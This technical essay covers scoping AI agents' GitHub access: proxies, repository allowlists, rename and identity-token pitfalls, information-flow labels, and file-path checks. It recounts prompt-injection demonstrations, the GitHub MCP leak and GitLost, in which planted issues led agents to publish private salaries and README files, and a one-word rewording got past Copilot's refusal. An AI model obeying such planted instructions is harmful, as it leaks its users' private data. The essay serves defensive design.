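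GitHub's *proxy* (2026), the documentation for this part of the program, explains that an environment variable makes gh send its requests to a local address instead of GitHub's. Because gh requires an encrypted connection, the proxy creates its own certificate, which the machine has to trust. The proxy can then read the full request, not just the hostname. For some GraphQL queries, it adds a request for the author's name, which the trust check requires.

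The environment variable redirects gh but not necessarily a Python script that contacts GitHub directly. The firewall and the agent's lack of credentials guard against such a script. GitHub's engineers aimed to give agents no secrets, but the safe outputs draft permits a read-only token in the agent's process. If that token covered acme/payroll and the firewall allowed connections to GitHub, the script could read payroll data without going through the proxy.

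Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of complete mediation requires a check on every access to every object. GitHub's REST interface has hundreds of addresses, so some requests will match none of the 25 patterns, even if each pattern covers several addresses. If the proxy forwards unmatched requests, the agent can use those addresses for any repository its token covers. If it refuses them, some gh commands stop working. The documentation for the proxy package (version 0.2.7, March 2026) and the gateway's overview (version 0.3.1, April 2026) don't specify which happens. GitHub has since replaced both versions, so a team should not assume either behavior in its own installation.

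A team could find out by requesting harmless data from a private test repository outside the list, at an address that the patterns don't cover. It should also test GraphQL, because one query can request data from several repositories, while the proxy's record of a match can hold only one owner and one repository. The check on the response would have to catch the others.

Two other gateways show how part of a request can escape a check. MuleSoft, which sells software for connecting business systems, documents a policy that checks GraphQL requests but lets persisted queries through without authorisation checks. In a persisted query, the client sends an identifier for a stored query instead of its text. The Agentic AI Foundation describes a gap in agentgateway, an open-source program, before version 1.4.0. If the body of a request exceeded a size limit, the gateway forwarded the whole body but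 gave the security rule only the first part, with no sign that the rest was missing. A rule that looked for forbidden text could miss it beyond the cut-off. An allowlist rule that stopped at the first repository name could likewise miss a second name later in the request.

Agentic Workflows also uses the proxy before the agent starts. For example, a set-up step might run gh to save a list of open issues in a file for the agent to read. If the author has set a minimum trust level, the proxy filters these calls by that level and by allowed-repos. It doesn't yet apply the lists of blocked users, trusted users and labels, which the system works out later. If an author turns this early proxy off, which is allowed, the gateway still filters the agent's own calls, but the agent can read whatever the set-up step saved to disk.

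### Five requests from the acme agent

Suppose a workflow in acme/site asks an agent to repair the footer. The workflow's author supplied her classic token for reading, so it covers all three acme repositories. She set allowed-repos to "current" and min-integrity to "approved". She lets the agent open one issue per run and names no other destination. The first four requests use MCP tools, and the fifth uses the same workflow in gh-proxy mode.

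| Request | Decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Read an issue on acme/site by a member of acme | Forward | The token and the list both cover the repository, and the author is trusted |
| Read a file in acme/payroll | Refuse | The token covers the repository, but the list does not |
| Search all of acme for "footer" | Forward, then filter | The request names no single repository, so the gateway checks each result and keeps those from acme/site by trusted authors |
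| Open an issue in acme/site-internal | Record, then reject after the agent exits | The author has permitted no destination except acme/site |
| Use gh to read acme/payroll at an address outside the proxy's patterns | Refuse, if the proxy denies by default | The proxy can't match the request to a rule, and the token would let it through |

The decision on the search assumes that the gateway checks each result's repository as well as its author. GitHub documents that individual items are removed for low trust but doesn't describe how the repository list applies to a search. If the list contained "acme/site*" instead of "current", the search could return items from acme/site-internal, which would pass the trust check because that repository is private.

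## Why a repository's name is a weak identifier

An allowlist entry for "acme/site" permits whichever repository has that name when a request arrives. That may no longer be the repository the developer had in mind, because people can rename repositories and reuse old names. GitHub also assigns each repository and each owner a numeric identifier, which stays the same when the name changes. If the developer's repository has the identifier 7001, a gateway that checks for 7001 will still match it after someone renames it.

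### Renames, transfers and reused names

According to GitHub's *Preview repository redirects* (2015), a repository's location changes when its owner renames it, renames the owning account or transfers it to someone else. A program that then requests the old location receives a response that redirects it to another address.

| Event | Repository identifier | Owner identifier | What GitHub does with a request for acme/site |
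|---|---|---|---|
| acme renames the repository | Unchanged | Unchanged | Redirects it, unless acme reuses the old name |
| acme renames its account | Unchanged | Unchanged | Redirects it, unless the next holder of "acme" creates a repository called "site" |
| acme transfers the repository | Unchanged | Becomes the new owner's | Redirects it, unless someone creates a repository or fork at the old location |
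| acme deletes the repository | No longer in use | Unchanged | Returns "not found" |
| Someone creates a new acme/site | New | That of whoever now holds the name "acme" | Responds from the new repository |

According to GitHub's *Renaming a repository*, the redirects also apply to Git commands, so a clone, fetch or push that uses the old name works as if it used the new one. The redirects don't cover actions, the packaged steps that workflows borrow from other repositories. If someone renames the repository that hosts an action, workflows that use it fail with an error.

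According to the Enterprise Server edition of GitHub's *Transferring a repository*, the new owner can administer the repository immediately after a transfer, and its secrets and deploy keys stay attached. The repository identifier also stays the same, so a gateway needs to compare the owner's identifier as well to detect that someone else is in control.

Once acme has renamed its account, anyone can claim the old name, according to GitHub's *Username changes*. But GitHub permanently retires some combinations of owner and repository name when an account is renamed. According to GitHub's *Username reference*, this applies only to public repositories that contain an action listed on GitHub's Marketplace, or that had more than 100 clones or 100 uses of GitHub Actions in the preceding week. A private repository such as acme/payroll doesn't qualify, and the repository for a small company's website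 probably wouldn't either. When GitHub introduced an earlier version of the rule in 2018, the programming blog *Space Cat, Prince Among Thieves* called it a "decent half step" and asked for permanent links to individual repositories instead.

### Four faulty comparisons

The simplest error is to make the name comparison case-sensitive, because GitHub ignores case. This only blocks legitimate requests if the gateway uses an allowlist, but it lets forbidden requests through if the gateway uses a blocklist. For example, a gateway that blocks "acme/payroll" would forward a request for "Acme/Payroll", and GitHub would return the payroll data. The gateway should convert both the requested name and the names on its list to lower case before comparing them.

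A redirect can take a request outside the grant after the request has passed the check. Suppose the developer uses the pattern "globex/*" to permit access to everything owned by Globex, a partner company. Globex once owned globex/wages but transferred it to acme, where it became acme/payroll. If the agent requests globex/wages, the name matches the pattern, but GitHub redirects the request to acme/payroll, which the developer's token can open.

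Many HTTP libraries follow redirects automatically, and GitHub's *Best practices for using the REST API* advises programmers to expect a redirect from any request and to follow it. A gateway should turn off automatic following, find out which repository the new address belongs to, and check that repository before continuing.

An old name can also come to refer to a different repository. Suppose acme renames its account to acme-web, but nobody updates the allowlist. A stranger then registers "acme" and creates a public repository called "site". The agent's next request for acme/site passes the check and returns the stranger's files. GitHub's trust filter wouldn't remove the stranger's issues, because the stranger owns the repository. This can also happen within one company, if acme renames acme/site to acme/site-old and reuses the old name for an unannounced product. The check fails because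 it compares only the name in the request with the name in the grant. The fix is to save both identifiers when the developer makes the grant, and refuse any repository whose identifiers differ.

A prefix wildcard such as "acme/site*" matches acme/site-internal and repositories that don't exist yet. If acme creates acme/site-salaries next year, the agent will be able to read it without anyone editing the list. File paths have the same problem. Listing exact names avoids it. If the developer needs a group of repositories, the gateway can expand the pattern once, show her the matches and save their identifiers. Each new repository then needs her approval, which could become tiresome in a team that creates them often.

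### Requests that carry no plain name

GitHub includes code search in the default tools of Agentic Workflows, so an agent can search across repositories without special configuration. The gateway has to filter the results even if the search text contains a repository's name, because the text may contain more than one.

GraphQL requests can be harder to interpret because they need not mention the repository. GitHub gives most objects, such as issues and pull requests, a node ID, a string that identifies the object anywhere on GitHub. GitHub's *Using global node IDs* describes how a program can take this ID from a REST response and use it to fetch the object directly through GraphQL. Greptile's *Every GitHub Object Has Two IDs* describes decoding a review comment's node ID and finding the comment's database ID in the last 32 bits. Greptile worked this out by experiment, so a security check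 that relied on it could fail if GitHub changed the format.

It is safer for the gateway to look up on GitHub which repository the object belongs to. For a read, it can request the repository in the same query and check the response before passing it on, but for a write, it has to look up the repository first.

REST requests can also identify a repository by number, as a GitHub employee confirmed in the company's community forum thread *Official support for looking up resources by ID*. A gateway that stores numeric IDs can compare the number directly, while one that stores only names has to look it up.

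Submodules make Git contact repositories that the user never named. A submodule is a link from one repository to a particular commit in another, and a file called .gitmodules records the other repository's address. If the agent clones acme/site with its submodules, Git also contacts every address in that file. A stranger whose change to the file is accepted could therefore choose an address for the agent's Git to contact. To prevent this, the harness can clone acme/site alone, check each address in the file, and then fetch only the permitted submodules. It has to repeat the check for submodules inside submodules.

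Forks can make even a correct name unreliable. A fork is a copy of a repository under another owner, and GitHub stores the commits of a repository and its forks together. Anyone who knows a commit's hash (the fingerprint that identifies it) can therefore use acme/site's address to open a commit that exists only in a stranger's fork. An agent that checks only the name may then read text that acme never accepted. Accepting only commits on acme/site's own branches prevents this.

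When the agent runs "git push origin", "origin" is a nickname for an address stored in the checkout. Git may contact a different address, because its settings can give pushes a separate address or replace the beginning of any address with other text. Companies use replacement, for example, to redirect traffic to internal copies. A harness should get the final push address from Git, after any replacement, and check that. It also has to prevent the agent from changing the settings between the check and the push.

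A token for acme/site alone would still keep the agent out of acme's other private repositories in all of these cases.

### Names and identifiers in identity tokens

An agent running as a workflow job may need a service outside GitHub, such as the cloud account that hosts the site. The job can request a workload identity token, a signed statement from GitHub identifying the repository the job is running for. The cloud provider verifies the signature and compares the token's claims, the facts it contains, with a trust rule the customer wrote. If they match, the provider issues a temporary credential.

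The most important claim is usually the subject. For a job on acme/site's main branch, GitHub's original format was:

`repo:acme/site:ref:refs/heads/main`

OpenID Connect, the standard behind these tokens, forbids reassigning a subject, according to GitHub's *OpenID Connect reference*. A subject made only of names can't guarantee this. If a stranger takes over the name acme and creates acme/site, the stranger's jobs can produce the same subject and get access to the original owner's cloud account. Microsoft's *Mutable subjects in federated identity credentials* (2026) calls this subject recycling and recommends deleting trust rules for jobs that no longer exist.

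Such leftover rules appear to be common. Skverer (2026), in *Sub:jugation*, examined cloud environments that his employer, the security company Astrix, monitors. Of the GitHub owner names trusted there, 14% in Amazon's cloud and 24% in Microsoft's were unregistered, so anyone could claim them. He also estimated that about eight cloud identities a month become open to takeover through public information alone. He multiplied roughly 60 deleted names a month by the 13% of public workflows that reveal their cloud identity, which assumes that deleted accounts reveal theirs as often as others do. Astrix sells tools for finding forgotten identities, and the organisations it monitors may not be typical.

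Trust rules have been able to use identifiers since January 2023, when GitHub added separate claims for the repository's and owner's identifiers (GitHub, 2023). But almost all rules still compare the subject claim as text, according to *Sleeper Squats* by the security company BoostSecurity. Some customers have little choice, because cloud providers differ in which other claims they can check.

In April 2026, GitHub (2026) announced a new format that puts the identifiers in the subject itself:

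`repo:acme@5000/site@7001:ref:refs/heads/main`

On github.com, repositories created, renamed or transferred after 15 July 2026 use this format. Owners of other repositories have to opt in, and GitHub Enterprise Server doesn't offer the format. A stranger's newly created acme/site would have the new kind of subject, which wouldn't match an old rule that expects "repo:acme/site:", so the change protects some customers who have forgotten their rules. It wouldn't protect a customer who had written "repo:acme*", because that wildcard accepts any owner identifier after the name.

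The first version of the format had a different flaw: GitHub joined the name and identifier with a hyphen, which ordinary names can also contain. Someone could therefore register an organisation whose name matched another organisation's name and identifier joined together. Old-format tokens from that organisation could then satisfy a rule written for the other organisation's new-format tokens. This put active organisations at risk as well as abandoned names. GitHub disabled the feature, which had been live for roughly a day, about an hour after BoostSecurity reported the problem. It later replaced the hyphen with "@", which GitHub names can't contain. BoostSecurity knew of no evidence that anyone had been compromised.

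The choice of claim determines what happens after each kind of change:

| What the trust rule compares | acme renames the repository | acme transfers it to another owner | A stranger re-creates the old name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject with names only | Refuses the job until someone updates the rule | Refuses the new owner's job | Accepts the stranger's job, if it has an old-format subject |
| Subject with names and identifiers | Refuses the job until someone updates the rule | Refuses the new owner's job | Refuses the stranger's job |
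| Repository identifier alone | Accepts the job | Accepts the new owner's job | Refuses the stranger's job |
| Repository and owner identifiers | Accepts the job | Refuses the new owner's job | Refuses the stranger's job |

GitLab's default subject also begins with a name, the project's path, but a project can use its identifier instead. Microsoft notes that, as a further precaution, GitLab refuses to issue identity tokens for a path that once belonged to a different project that has since been deleted or renamed.

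An identifier can still refer to the wrong project. When someone proposes a change from a fork, GitLab may run the job in the original project, while the path in the token's subject is the fork's. GitLab's *Connect to cloud services* describes a claim that identifies the project running the job. A subject that begins with this claim doesn't show that the code came from a fork, so GitLab advises customers who want to exclude jobs from forks to also require a protected branch.

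### Showing the name and enforcing the identifier

Names are much easier for people to review than numeric identifiers. A colleague reading a workflow file can see that "acme/payroll" doesn't belong in a website repair, but would probably miss a wrong digit in 7001. Names also keep working when acme deliberately deletes a repository and creates a replacement, whereas someone has to update a list of identifiers. GitHub's new subject format includes both, so a reviewer can read the name while the cloud provider also compares the number.

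A maintainer of a package on PyPI, the main public index of Python packages, can authorise a GitHub workflow to publish new versions by entering the repository owner's name, the repository's name and the workflow's file name. According to PyPI's *Internals and Technical Details*, PyPI then looks up the owner's identifier and stores it. When a job asks to publish, PyPI compares the stored identifier with the one in the job's identity token and refuses if they differ. If the identifiers and the other details match, it issues a credential that lasts 15 minutes. BoostSecurity credits this design with protecting PyPI from the hyphen flaw. However, PyPI doesn't check the repository's own identifier, so it would accept a replacement repository with the same name under the same owner.

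A gateway for acme could use the same approach for both identifiers:

1. The developer selects acme/site by name. The gateway looks it up and shows her the owner and whether the repository is public or private.
2. When she confirms, the gateway saves the host (github.com), the owner identifier 5000 and the repository identifier 7001. It keeps the name as a label.
3. For each request, the gateway finds out which repository the request would reach and compares the host and both identifiers with the saved ones.
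4. It sends a permitted request to an address that contains the repository identifier, if GitHub offers one, so that a rename between the check and the request can't change the target.
5. If the identifiers match but the name has changed, the gateway updates the label and tells the developer. If either identifier differs, it refuses the request until she makes a new grant.

The fourth step may be hard to apply everywhere because GitHub's staff were still discussing official support for numeric lookups in the forum thread. Where GitHub accepts only a name, the gateway can check the identifier in the response to a read, but a small risk remains for writes.

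The gateway saves the host because an identifier is unique only within the service that assigned it. A repository on a company's own GitHub server could also have the number 7001. PyPI (2026) fixed a related omission after the security firm Trail of Bits audited its code. When looking up which GitHub workflow could publish a package, PyPI didn't properly distinguish github.com from companies' own GitHub servers. The auditors rated the finding informational, their lowest level.

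The same audit found a serious error in how PyPI handled transfers. When a project moved from one organisation to another, teams from the old organisation kept their access, and the new owner couldn't see this in the list of collaborators. The records still pointed to the correct project, but PyPI hadn't withdrawn the old permissions. PyPI found no past transfer that had left such access behind. It now deletes those permissions during a transfer and checks that a team belongs to the project's current organisation before granting access.

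## Leaks between repositories the agent may read and write

Suppose acme wants the careers page on its public site to show current salary ranges from acme/payroll. The developer allows the agent to read acme/payroll and to open pull requests on acme/site. Her token covers both repositories, and the gateway has the right identifiers for each. The agent could paste an employee's salary into a pull request that anyone can read, and no boundary check would stop it. Each check tests only whether the agent may use one repository in one way, not where the text of a write came from.

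The agent could leak private data by accident, for example by quoting a whole payroll file to explain its change. An attacker could also cause a leak with a prompt injection. In *GitHub MCP Exploited*, Willison names three conditions for such an attack, which he calls the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to malicious instructions, and a way to send data out. The careers task meets all three if the agent also reads the issues that strangers post on acme/site.

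### The GitHub MCP case

Marco Milanta and Luca Beurer-Kellner of Invariant Labs, a security company in Zurich, demonstrated the GitHub MCP leak in May 2025. According to the company's *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025), they used a GitHub account with several private repositories and a public one containing a simple Pac-Man game. They connected the account to Claude Desktop, Anthropic's chat application, through GitHub's MCP server. Then they posted an issue on the game's repository with a prompt injection that asked for information about the game's author.

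They acted as the account's owner and asked Claude 4 Opus to look at the open issues in the public repository. The agent read the planted issue, collected data from the private repositories and opened a pull request on the public one. The pull request named private repositories and revealed the owner's salary and plan to move to South America.

Claude Desktop asks the user to confirm each tool call by default, so a careful owner could have stopped the agent when it first tried to read a private repository. Invariant Labs believes many users choose "Always Allow" instead, but gives no figures. DevClass's *Researchers warn of prompt injection vulnerability in GitHub MCP* adds that checking every call is burdensome when an agent makes many.

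The demonstration used one conversation on an account set up for it, so it shows that the leak is possible but not how often an attempt would succeed. Claude 4 Opus is well over a year old, and newer models may respond differently to the same issue. Invariant Labs, which sells software for guarding agents, called the problem a critical vulnerability. But it also said that the MCP server's code has no flaw and that GitHub can't fix the problem by patching it. DevClass agreed that everything was working as designed, since the owner had given the agent permission to read the private repositories and to open the pull request.

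DevClass also reported a proposal to show agents only content written by people who can push to the repository. It considered the proposal crude because the filter would hide many useful contributions. The "approved" trust level in GitHub Agentic Workflows now applies a similar filter, with the same drawback.

### GitLost

On 6 July 2026, Noma Security published a similar attack, which it named GitLost, on GitHub Agentic Workflows. Levi's *GitLost* describes a workflow that reads an issue's title and body when someone assigns the issue, then posts a comment in reply. The workflow could also read the organisation's other repositories, including private ones.

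Noma's researchers posted an issue on a public repository that looked like a request from a vice-president of sales after a customer meeting. An automation assigned the issue, which started the agent. The agent fetched the README files from the public repository and a private one, then posted both in a public comment. According to SiliconANGLE's *‘GitLost’ vulnerability let GitHub’s AI workflows leak private repositories* (2026), the researchers also targeted a third repository, but it was public and had no README.

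Expert Insights' *Researchers Trick Misconfigured GitHub AI Agent Into Leaking a Private Repo* (2026) reports that GitHub Copilot refused the planted instruction when it appeared alone, but carried it out when the researchers put one ordinary linking word in front. According to Noma, the model then took the instruction for a continuation of its existing task. Levi found the wording by trying variations, as an attacker would. This one success shows that the refusal can't be relied on, but not how often it fails.

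Expert Insights notes that Noma used its own repositories, which is easy to miss in other coverage. SecurityWeek's *Critical Vulnerability Exposes GitHub Agentic Workflows to Prompt Injection*, for example, reports that Noma "discovered" a workflow with these settings. Strangers can't normally assign issues in someone else's repository, so an attack on this workflow needs an automation that assigns new issues or a member who assigns them without reading them closely, although Noma says that an attacker only had to open an issue and wait. Levi reports that other triggers worked too.

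The limits on writing in Agentic Workflows did not block this comment. The workflow's author had allowed comments, and this one went to the default destination, the workflow's own repository.

The trust filter could have stopped a real stranger's issue from reaching the agent. But a workflow that answers questions from the public has to accept strangers' issues, so its author would need to lower the minimum trust level.

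Noma recommends never treating user-controlled content as trusted instructions. This is hard when the agent's job is to respond to requests. InfoQ's *Indirect Prompt Injection Exploits GitHub's AI Agent to Leak Private Repository Data* (2026) quotes a Hacker News commenter, mcv, who points out that people who write to such an agent intend their text as instructions.

### Flaw or misconfiguration

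Noma calls GitLost a critical vulnerability in GitHub's product. In an interview for *GitLost Flaw Lets Attackers Trick GitHub AI Agent Into Leaking Private Repos*, Levi attributed the flaw to a mismatch between what the agent is permitted to access and where its inputs come from. The agent could read private repositories throughout the organisation, but it took its instructions from a public one.

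Expert Insights puts more of the blame on the workflow's author for giving the agent too many permissions. GitHub's FAQ supports this view, because it tells authors to configure a token for reading other repositories. A workflow that runs in acme/site without extra credentials couldn't have leaked acme/payroll in this way.

GitHub's response is known mainly from other people's reports. Shortly after the disclosure, The Next Web's *'GitLost'* reported that GitHub had not replied to questions from The Register, a technology news site. GitHub also had not added Noma's proposed documentation note warning teams about sharing keys between repositories. By 30 July, according to Callahan (2026), in *GitLost*, GitHub had updated the documentation to describe the vulnerable configuration but had not issued a security advisory, a public statement or a CVE (an entry in the public catalogue of software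 flaws). Callahan concludes that GitHub regards the problem as one of configuration. Kiteworks' *GitHub's AI Agent Leaked Private Code With One Word*, a newsletter from a company that sells data-security software, also reports the documentation change and adds that Noma believes the design flaw remains.

Callahan lists the measures that GitHub recommends:

- limit the agent's token to a single repository
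- restrict what workflows write in public
- restrict whose content the agent acts on
- have a person review the outputs

For a workflow that only answers issues, these measures are easy to adopt, and an author who ignores them has made a mistake. But the careers page agent has a legitimate reason to read acme/payroll and write to acme/site, and GitHub documents no setting that allows both and automatically blocks payroll data from reaching acme/site. The author can only give up one of the two permissions or have someone read every pull request before it becomes public. Noma's demonstration exposed an avoidable configuration, but the product also lacks a control that some workflows need.

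### One repository per session

Invariant Labs proposed a rule for preventing leaks between repositories, which Guardrails, its product for checking tool calls, would enforce. When two calls in the same session are both on a list of repository operations, Guardrails compares their "repo" and "owner" arguments and reports a violation if either differs. It checks both because two owners could each have a repository called "site".

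In effect, the agent can use only the first repository it accesses in a session. In the Pac-Man case, the agent would have requested the issues in the game's repository first. Guardrails would then have blocked a call that named one of the private repositories, whatever instructions the planted issue contained.

The rule can't compare arguments that a call doesn't have. A search across the developer's account may contain only a query, yet return text from acme/payroll. If the agent then opened a pull request on acme/site, Guardrails would have no second repository name to compare. The same problem affects calls that create a gist or a new repository, because the destination doesn't exist yet. The Pac-Man leak included the names of private repositories, which an agent might get from a search.

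Like the gateway's repository list, the rule misses data that the agent moves without GitHub's MCP server, for example by reading /work/payroll from disk or sending an email through another MCP server.

Saved notes can carry data from one session to the next. Suppose the agent reads acme/payroll on Monday and saves some salaries in its notes. On Tuesday it reads those notes while editing acme/site, and the salaries end up on the public site, even though each session used only one repository.

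GitHub reduces this risk in the shared cache of Agentic Workflows. The cache key includes a short hash of the workflow's repository list and trust settings, so a run that can read only acme/site should not receive the cache of a run that could read acme/payroll. GitHub also keeps data from runs at different trust levels in separate branches. These measures don't help if both runs have the same settings, for example if the workflow's author always allows all repositories.

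The rule also blocks a lot of harmless work. An agent working on acme/site-internal couldn't look up a function in a public library's repository, although reading public code reveals no secrets. It couldn't copy bug reports from acme/site into a private tracking repository either. Guardrails checks only whether two names differ, so it treats a transfer from public to private the same as the reverse. Invariant Labs criticises token permissions for being too rigid, but a token for both repositories would allow the work that Invariant's rule blocks.

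### Secrecy and integrity labels

Information-flow control is a more flexible method that accounts for the direction of a transfer. GitHub Next bases the gateway's trust filter on a version called decentralised information flow control. The agent and each piece of data have two labels, each of which is a set of tags. The secrecy label records which private sources the data came from, and the integrity label records how far the data can be trusted.

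Write S(x) for the secrecy label of a resource x and I(x) for its integrity label, and S(a) and I(a) for the agent's own labels. The symbol ⊆ means that every tag in the set on the left is also in the set on the right. GitHub Next's rules are then:

- The agent may read x if S(x) ⊆ S(a) and I(a) ⊆ I(x).
- The agent may write to x if S(a) ⊆ S(x) and I(x) ⊆ I(a).

The tag P marks data from acme/payroll, so that repository's secrecy label is {P}. Because acme/site is public, its secrecy label is the empty set, ∅.

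| Request | Secrecy test | Agent with no tags | Agent with tag P |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read acme/site | ∅ ⊆ S(a) | Allow | Allow |
| Read acme/payroll | {P} ⊆ S(a) | Refuse | Allow |
| Write to acme/site | S(a) ⊆ ∅ | Allow | Refuse |
| Write to acme/payroll | S(a) ⊆ {P} | Allow | Allow |

No label lets the agent both read acme/payroll and write to acme/site. To read payroll data, the agent needs the tag P, and to write to the public site, it must have no tags. Unlike Invariant's rule, these tests allow an agent with tag P to read acme/site and write what it finds there to acme/payroll. An agent with no tags can write to acme/payroll without being able to read it, provided its token and grant allow the write.

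The tests are stricter when the agent uses two private repositories. Let Q be the tag for acme/site-internal. An agent with both tags can read both repositories but write to neither, because {P, Q} is not a subset of {P} or of {Q}. This restriction makes sense if some readers of acme/site-internal aren't allowed to see salaries. If everyone at acme may read both, the company could give both repositories the same tag, and the agent could then move data freely between them.

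The integrity tests work in the opposite direction. In a simplified version of GitHub's levels, "none" has no tags, "unapproved" has {U}, "approved" has {U, A} and "merged" has {U, A, M}. An agent labelled {U, A} can read a member's issue on acme/site, because that issue is also labelled {U, A}. It can't read a stranger's issue labelled ∅, because {U, A} is not a subset of ∅. It also can't push directly to a main branch labelled {U, A, M}, so it would have to open a pull request and let a person merge it.

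Either label could have stopped a stranger from using GitLost. The integrity test would have kept the stranger's issue away from the agent, and the secrecy test would have kept the private README out of the public comment. The secrecy test would also prevent accidental leaks and attacks from a trusted account. GitHub Next acknowledges that if an attacker takes over a maintainer's account, the gateway still labels the attacker's comments as approved.

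The agent itself needs a secrecy label because a model can summarise, translate or encode what it has read. GitHub's threat model includes an agent that encodes secrets in public issues, pull requests or comments. A filter that searched outgoing text for known salaries could miss a figure written in words. Once payroll data is in the model's context, anything the model writes could depend on that data, so it is safest to assume that everything does.

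Because of this assumption, an agent with tag P can't repair the footer on acme/site, even if the repair has nothing to do with salaries. Under GitHub Next's rules, the agent must have the tag before it reads payroll data, so the restriction applies even if it never opens acme/payroll. Some other systems add tags only as the agent reads. The agent could then repair the footer first and open acme/payroll afterwards, but it couldn't edit the public site again without a fresh context.

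In GitHub's design, a program called a guard assigns the labels. The guard for GitHub contains rules specific to the service, for example that a collaborator's review comment counts as approved. It examines each call's arguments and the details returned with the response. A small reference monitor then compares the sets of tags, and this comparison doesn't depend on what the tags mean. To support another service, such as the issue tracker Jira, programmers would write a new guard and leave the monitor unchanged.

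This keeps the monitor simple enough to verify, but its decisions depend on accurate labels. If a guard labels a search result from acme/payroll as public, the monitor lets the agent publish it. A tag that contains the repository's name can also become wrong after a rename.

The careers page needs an exception, because acme wants the salary ranges to become public. Someone has to declassify them, which means removing the secrecy tag from that specific text. The agent can't make this decision, since it could be following a planted instruction. A person could approve the exact figures, and an ordinary program could then add them to the page. GitHub Next already offers something similar for integrity. If the workflow's author enables it, a maintainer can raise a comment's trust level by giving it a thumbs-up. An equivalent for secrecy would need more care, because acme can't take back a salary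 that someone has already copied.

### What GitHub's gateway enforces

The gateway in Agentic Workflows has settings for secrecy labels, but they offer less protection than the rules above. GitHub's overview of version 0.3.1, from April 2026, describes two kinds of policy. An "allow-only" policy applies to servers the agent reads from, and it lists the repositories and sets the minimum trust level. A "write-sink" policy applies to servers that receive the agent's output, such as the safe outputs server, and it lists the secrecy tags the server accepts.

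GitHub gives authors a table for working out the second list from the first. With acme's names filled in, it reads:

| Repositories the agent may read | Tags the write-sink accepts |
|---|---|
| "all" or "public" | "*", meaning everything |
| "acme/payroll" | "private:acme/payroll" |
| "acme/*" | "private:acme" |
| "acme/site*" | "private:acme/site*" |

When allowed-repos is "public", it is harmless for the write-sink to accept everything, because the agent can't read private repositories through these tools. With "all", the agent can read every private repository its token covers, and the write-sink accepts data from any of them. "All" is the default, so an author who adds a broad token and leaves the other settings alone gets no protection from the write-sink. Under these settings, a workflow with organisation-wide read access, like the one in GitLost, could publish a private README.

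Listing exact names wouldn't protect the careers page either. If the author lists acme/payroll as a source, she should, according to the table, make the write-sink accept payroll data. But this write-sink is the safe outputs server, which only records the agent's request. The text ends up in acme/site, whose secrecy label is empty. To stop the leak, GitHub would have to compare the agent's label with acme/site's. The documented check is only whether acme/site is a permitted target, which it is.

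An author could leave payroll's tag off the accepted list. If the gateway enforced the list, an agent carrying that tag could not send anything to the safe outputs server, not even a comment meant for acme/payroll.

GitHub's documents also differ on how much the gateway does. The overview presents these policies as a control on both leaks of private data and untrusted content. In its post on integrity filtering, GitHub Next says the gateway labels and tracks data from private repositories but does "not yet prevent leaks to unauthorized destinations". The post describes blocking as future work, to cover sources such as Slack and Jira as well as GitHub. This more cautious account fits the table better, since a write-sink set up that way accepts whatever the agent was allowed to read.

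Agentic Workflows has since become generally available. *GitHub Makes Agentic Workflows Generally Available with Isolation and Budget Controls* (InfoQ, November 2026) notes that the read-only defaults and separate write jobs don't protect workflows that give the agent direct write permissions or use custom jobs. These protections wouldn't stop a leak like GitLost either, because the agent only needs to read a private file and request a public comment. Unless GitHub documents that secrecy labels now block writes, acme should assume that a workflow that can read acme/payroll and comment on acme/site can publish salaries.

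For the careers page, acme could divide the work between two workflows. One would run in acme/payroll and propose the salary ranges in a pull request there. Someone on the finance team would check the figures and give the approved ones to a second workflow in acme/site, which would update the page. GitHub's default access would be enough for both workflows, so neither agent would need an extra token. The agent that writes to the public site would never have the payroll files in its context.

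## Checking file paths against a workspace folder

The developer's laptop has copies of the repositories in /work/site, /work/site-internal and /work/payroll. A narrow token or a gateway's repository list doesn't protect these local copies, so the harness has to check whether each file is in the workspace, the folder she has allowed the agent to use.

If a tool call contains a relative path, such as "footer.html", the harness joins it to the working directory, which is the session's current folder. It then checks whether the result is inside the workspace folder. When the operating system opens the file, it interprets the path by its own rules, and many flaws in these checks occur because the harness's comparison doesn't match those rules.

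### From text prefixes to canonical paths

The table shows what five versions of the check do when the workspace is /work/site. The entry /work/site/shared is a symbolic link that points to /work/site-internal. In the last row only, /work is also a symbolic link, pointing to /data/work, because the developer has moved her projects to a larger disk.

| Requested path | Text prefix | Prefix plus separator | Relative parts collapsed | Links resolved in the request only | Canonical paths compared |
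|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| /work/payroll/june.csv | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse |
| /work/site-internal/plan.md | Allow | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse |
| /work/site/../site-internal/plan.md | Allow | Allow | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse |
| /work/site/shared/plan.md | Allow | Allow | Allow | Refuse | Refuse |
| /work/site/footer.html, with /work a link | Allow | Allow | Allow | Refuse | Allow |

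The weakest check tests whether the requested path begins with the characters "/work/site". The path to the internal plan also begins with those characters, so it passes.

Claude Code had this flaw. *CVE-2025-54794* (2025), an entry in GitLab's advisory database, attributes it to matching path prefixes instead of comparing canonical paths. An attacker needed a folder whose path began with the same text as the working directory's, or a way to create one, and also needed a way to get untrusted content into the agent's context. On the acme laptop, /work/site-internal meets the first condition, and a stranger's issue on acme/site could meet the second. Anthropic fixed the flaw in version 0.2.111 and has since forced users of versions before 1.0.24 to update.

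GitLab's entry rates the flaw 9.1 out of 10, while MITRE's *CVE-2025-54794* (2025), the record in the public CVE catalogue, gives 7.7. The scores use different versions of the rating scale. The newer version, used for the 7.7, has a separate field for conditions that must already exist before an attack, and the record marks it as "present". The US cybersecurity agency CISA noted no exploitation when it assessed the flaw on 5 August 2025. Both ratings concern attacks, but an agent that picked the wrong folder by mistake would also have passed the faulty check.

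Elad Beber of the security company Cymulate reported that flaw, as well as an earlier one of the same kind in the Filesystem MCP server, a reference program that gives agents file tools for a list of allowed folders. According to GitLab's *CVE-2025-53110* (2025), the server could open unintended files if their paths began with the same text as an allowed folder's path. The server's own check matters because, according to Anthropic, local MCP servers run outside Claude Code's sandbox with the user's full access.

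Adding a separator fixes the prefix error. The harness then accepts only "/work/site" itself or a path that begins with "/work/site/", so it rejects "/work/site-internal". The path in the third row still passes because it begins with "/work/site/". Its two dots mean "the parent folder", so the operating system goes up to /work and then down into /work/site-internal.

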